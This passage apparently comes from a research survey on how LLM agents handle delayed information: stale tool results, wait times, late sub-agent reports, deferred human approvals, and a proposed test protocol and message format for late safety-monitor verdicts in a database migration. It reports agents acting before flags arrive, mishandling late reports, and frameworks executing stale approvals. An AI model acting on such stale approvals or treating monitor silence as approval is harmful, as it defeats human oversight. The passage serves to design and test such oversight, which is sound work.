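Differences of a few points probably mean little, since Qwen-Max scored 25.6% in the main test, lower than in any of these. Two turns is also a much shorter delay than the 64 steps of a thirty-minute review. But these models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may cope better.

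Frequent switching between tasks wasn't enough, because some small models switched often and still lost track of what they were waiting for. Showing a model one successful example helped somewhat, raising Llama 3.1 8B's score from 1.3% to 6.7% and Qwen2.5-72B's from 31.0% to 34.6%.

### Noticing that information is out of date

An agent that continues without a verdict relies on older information, so it needs to judge when that information is too old. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tested this judgment with conversations from 76 scenarios, ranging from published specifications to stock prices. Each conversation ended with a question that the model could answer by using an earlier tool result or calling the tool again. The researchers varied the time before the last question and asked at least five people which response they preferred. They kept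 the 3,016 cases with a clear preference.

Their score averages two rates:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\Pr(\text{calls the tool} \mid \text{people want a call}) + \Pr(\text{answers directly} \mid \text{people want an answer})\bigr].$$

Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. With a timestamp on every message, no model exceeded 65%. The timestamps made most models call tools more often, whether or not a fresh check was needed.

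Models also called tools more in longer conversations, which suggests that they judge the age of information partly by the number of turns. Counting turns is a reasonable shortcut for the migration agent when its own steps cause the damage. It fails if the agent pauses overnight while other people edit the records, because hours pass in a single turn.

A general reminder to consider elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Training on some of the scenarios greatly improved performance on the rest, though Cheng and colleagues could only train models with up to 8 billion parameters. An operator who can't retrain a model should therefore have software check the age of a result before any risky action.

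### Learning how long to wait

Agents can also adjust how long they wait. She, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Wait*, simulated three operations on a computer cluster that took 35, 45 and 55 seconds on average, with random variation. After starting an operation, the agent chose how long to sleep and then checked whether the operation had finished. Before the next episode, it saw which operation it had run, how many checks it had made and how long everything had taken. The score for each episode was

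$$N_{\text{check}} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{T_{\text{confirm}} - T_{\text{true}}}{T_{\text{true}}}\right),$$

where $N_{\text{check}}$ is the number of checks, $T_{\text{true}}$ is when the operation finished and $T_{\text{confirm}}$ is when the agent found out. The best possible score is 1. Waiting 69% too long counts the same as making a second check, since $e^{0.69} \approx 2$.

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with long waits and shortened them over the first 12 episodes. GPT-5.1 chose good waits from the start. Qwen3-next slept for 60 seconds every time, which scores 1.1 on a 55-second operation but 2.0 on a 35-second one. Gemini and Claude's learning was partly instruction-following, because the prompt told the agents to begin with a cautious estimate and reduce it.

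Safety verdicts tell an agent less about delays than these operations did, since every operation finished and the agent found out when. If a monitor sends only flags, the agent never learns when the review of a good action ended. The operator should therefore give the agent the measured distribution of delays instead of expecting the agent to infer it.

### Carrying out actions on time

More recent models still have trouble with timing. *Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that involve physical devices, many of them simulated. Fifteen tasks in a simulated smart home had timing requirements, such as running a device for a set period or cancelling a scheduled action that had become unsafe. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 met every timing requirement on 10 of the 15 tasks. Codex did so on 8, both with GPT-6 Astra and with GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference of two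 tasks could easily be due to chance.

Codex and Claude Code often scheduled an action correctly, but the device was in the wrong state at a later checkpoint, or the room didn't reach its target by the deadline. The same three combinations scored between 92% and 95% on the smart-home tasks overall, so a high average score can hide frequent timing failures. An agent that schedules the release of a staged batch should also check afterwards that the release happened and that nobody had flagged the batch in the meantime.

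Scores depended heavily on the software around the model. Opus 5 scored 94% overall in the smart home with Claude Code but 45% with Factory Droid, another coding agent.

Waiting for more evidence didn't reliably help either. In a separate task, agents diagnosed health conditions from patients' readings and chose how many more hours of data to see. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol used 6.4 hours on average and named a correct condition first in 56.7% of cases. When forced to use nine hours, it did so in 53.3%. Opus 5 scored 55.6% using 48 hours of data with one piece of agent software, and 73.3% using 35 hours with another.

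### When reports and approvals come late

In *Async-RBench* (2026), Zeng, Ou and colleagues tested what agents do when a late report affects work they have already finished. A main agent gave parts of a task to sub-agents and kept working. A controller held each report until the main agent reached a chosen point in the task, so the report arrived after the work it affected. Nine agents attempted 200 tasks three times with late reports and three times with all reports delivered together. They completed 26.0% of tasks when reports were late and 29.7% when they arrived together.

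The researchers also scored each response to a late report from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent changed what it should, left valid work alone, avoided forbidden changes and repeated the necessary checks. Scores averaged 40.2 for outdated reports, 12.2 when a sub-agent failed and 8.6 for duplicates. Agents that finished before the report arrived received a zero, which explains some of the low scores. Telling three of the agents to rebuild their plans after every report raised their scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points.

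The closest experiment to delayed safety decisions concerns human approvals. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, gave GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 simulated customer-service cases in which a person approved or rejected an action, sometimes with other conversation in between. The agents never carried out a rejected action in 300 trials, but they left 7 of 300 approved actions unfinished. Three of these were among the 48 approvals in the two groups labelled as deferred, and four were among the other 252. The rate was higher for deferred approvals, but the numbers are too small to be sure that deferral made a difference. The experiment didn't vary the length of the delay.

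The surrounding software made more serious errors, which a better model wouldn't have prevented. In one test, a person approved a bank transfer on condition that a minimum balance remained, and another payment then used up the money. The agent framework Agno made the transfer anyway in all four such cases with each model. Another framework, CrewAI, saved every approval but failed to resume half of the 672 approved actions after certain kinds of pause.

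*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) calls the first kind of error a stale approval. Suppose a team of agents has spent 9 of its 10 credits and asks a person to approve spending one more. If another agent spends the last credit before the person answers, spending the approved credit would take the team over its limit. The system must either reserve the credit while the person decides or check the budget again when the approval arrives. Peng and Wu tested this with scripted requests, without a language model.

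No published experiment seems to have varied how late a safety flag or an audit finding reaches an LLM agent. The results above suggest that agents will act too early and handle late flags badly, but they don't show how often, so an operator who needs to know has to run a test.

### A test protocol

The migration can serve as the test. The agent works on a copy of the database in which the tester has planted harmful batches, so the tester knows the correct verdict on each batch. A scripted monitor releases the verdicts after a set number of agent steps, including steps spent waiting, so the delay is the same for fast and slow models.

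The tester then runs the same batches with different schedules:

- every verdict immediately, as a control
- every verdict after 5, 10, 20 or 64 steps
- verdicts out of order
- one verdict in ten missing

Each schedule should run both with a monitor that sends all-clears and with one that sends only flags, because silence means something different in each case.

The control is necessary because agents also fail for reasons unrelated to delay. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, agents failed about 70% of tasks even when all the reports came together, so late delivery accounted for only a small part of the failures. Zeng and colleagues also used a second control worth copying, in which they recorded what the agent would have done without seeing the report and scored it the same way. For three agents, these actions scored between 3.7 and 16.1, compared with 19.2 to 39.7 for the agents' real responses.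 Without this control, an agent that paused for another reason could get credit for responding to a flag.

The tester measures premature actions and needless waiting by comparing each choice with the calculated optimum. With the values from the running example and a verdict on every batch, acting immediately is worth 0.58 and waiting $d$ steps is worth $0.908 - 0.02d$.

| Delay | Best choice | Average loss per batch from always acting | Average loss per batch from always waiting |
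|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | wait | 0.328 | 0 |
| 5 | wait | 0.228 | 0 |
| 10 | wait | 0.128 | 0 |
| 20 | act | 0 | 0.072 |
| 64 | act | 0 | 0.952 |

A test needs delays on both sides of the break-even point, which is 16.4 steps here. Otherwise, an agent could get a perfect score by always waiting if all the delays are short, or by always acting if they are all long. To see whether a poor choice comes from bad estimates or bad decisions, the tester can run the test once with the probabilities and losses in the prompt and once without them.

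Scoring the choices takes far fewer batches than scoring the outcomes. Because harm is rare and large, the payoff from writing a batch has a standard deviation of about 2.9. The loss from always acting at a delay of ten steps is 0.128, and measuring the average payoff to within that amount would take about 2,000 batches.

To check for repeated mistakes, the tester plants a fault that makes every batch harmful from batch 40 onwards. If the flag takes 12 steps to arrive, an agent that never slows down will write 12 harmful batches first. An agent that writes fewer has limited its pending work or noticed another sign of trouble, such as failed log-ins. The tester should count harmful batches written after the flag separately, because by then the agent has been warned.

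The last measure is the response to a flag on a finished action. The three explanations for the flag on batch 40 from the start make a good test, because each requires a different response:

| Cause | Batches to repair | Should the migration continue before a repair to the script? |
|---|---|---|
| The script misreads a date in every batch | 40 to 51 | no |
| The same fault, but the agent replaced the script at step 45 | 40 to 44 | yes |
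| One unusual customer file | 40 | yes |

The agent must be able to find the cause by inspecting the records and logs. The tester can then score the repair, whether the agent left alone the work it should not have touched, and the checks it ran afterwards. Sending the same flag again after the repair tests whether the agent repeats work unnecessarily.

Detecting rare failures takes many runs. Deng and colleagues saw no rejected action go ahead in 100 trials of each model, but this is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a thousand runs takes about 3,000 runs with no failures. The test should also use the same agent software and approval system as the real migration, given how much these affected the results above.

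### What a verdict message should contain

Suppose the agent has just written batch 51 when it receives the message "unsafe action detected". The flag refers to batch 40, but batch 51 is the latest action in the conversation, so the agent may well repair batch 51 and leave batch 40 as it is. This mistake is less likely when the delay is short. In *MCAIR* (2026), a monitor's flag on a risky step reaches the agent at its next model call, when there is little doubt about which action was flagged.

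An agent can learn safety rules from bare warnings if it can try the same task repeatedly. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash small games and written scenarios with hidden dangers. After every few attempts, the model revised its safety rules. A single warning for a whole attempt eventually worked as well as warnings that identified the exact step, although learning sometimes took one round longer. The model could compare attempts that produced a warning with those that didn't. A migration agent usually has only one attempt, and Gallego didn't test late warnings.

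A verdict on batch 40 that arrives at step 52 could contain the following:

| Part of the message | Example | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Batch 40, written with script version 3 | Repairing the latest batch |
| When the agent acted | Step 40, twelve steps ago | Ignoring everything done since |
| When the monitor reviewed it | Step 50, using the records as they were at step 48 | Treating the verdict as a report on the present |
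| Finding and evidence | Flag: 14 payments attached to the wrong customers, with a list | Guessing what went wrong |
| What remains pending | Batches 41 to 51, none reviewed | Taking silence as approval |
| Required response | Stop dependent batches, but other work may continue | Halting everything, or nothing |

The time of a review matters even when the verdict is good. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, one sub-agent reports that a program passes its tests, and another then changes the program. The report is still true of the old version, but the main agent has to rerun the tests before releasing the new one. The message should include the verdict's age in steps, because the agent may not work it out from timestamps. This may not be enough, since Cheng and colleagues found little improvement when they gave models the elapsed time directly. The message should therefore also list which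 later actions need checking.

The monitor in *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) has a useful format for the evidence. It checks a model's written reasoning and sends the type of error, a confidence score, a quotation of the faulty passage and a short explanation. A migration monitor could list the damaged records instead of quoting a passage.

The agent should receive an identifier as soon as an action becomes pending, so that it can later match the verdict to the action. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes an approval system that does this. The system also returns an estimated wait, lets the agent work on something else, and notifies it when the reviewer decides. An approval should also name the exact action and conditions it covers, so that the agent can't reuse it for a later batch.

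If no message arrives in time, the system should record the outcome as unknown. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) recommends this for requests that time out, and has the system look up the original request by its identifier before resending anything, to avoid duplicate payments.
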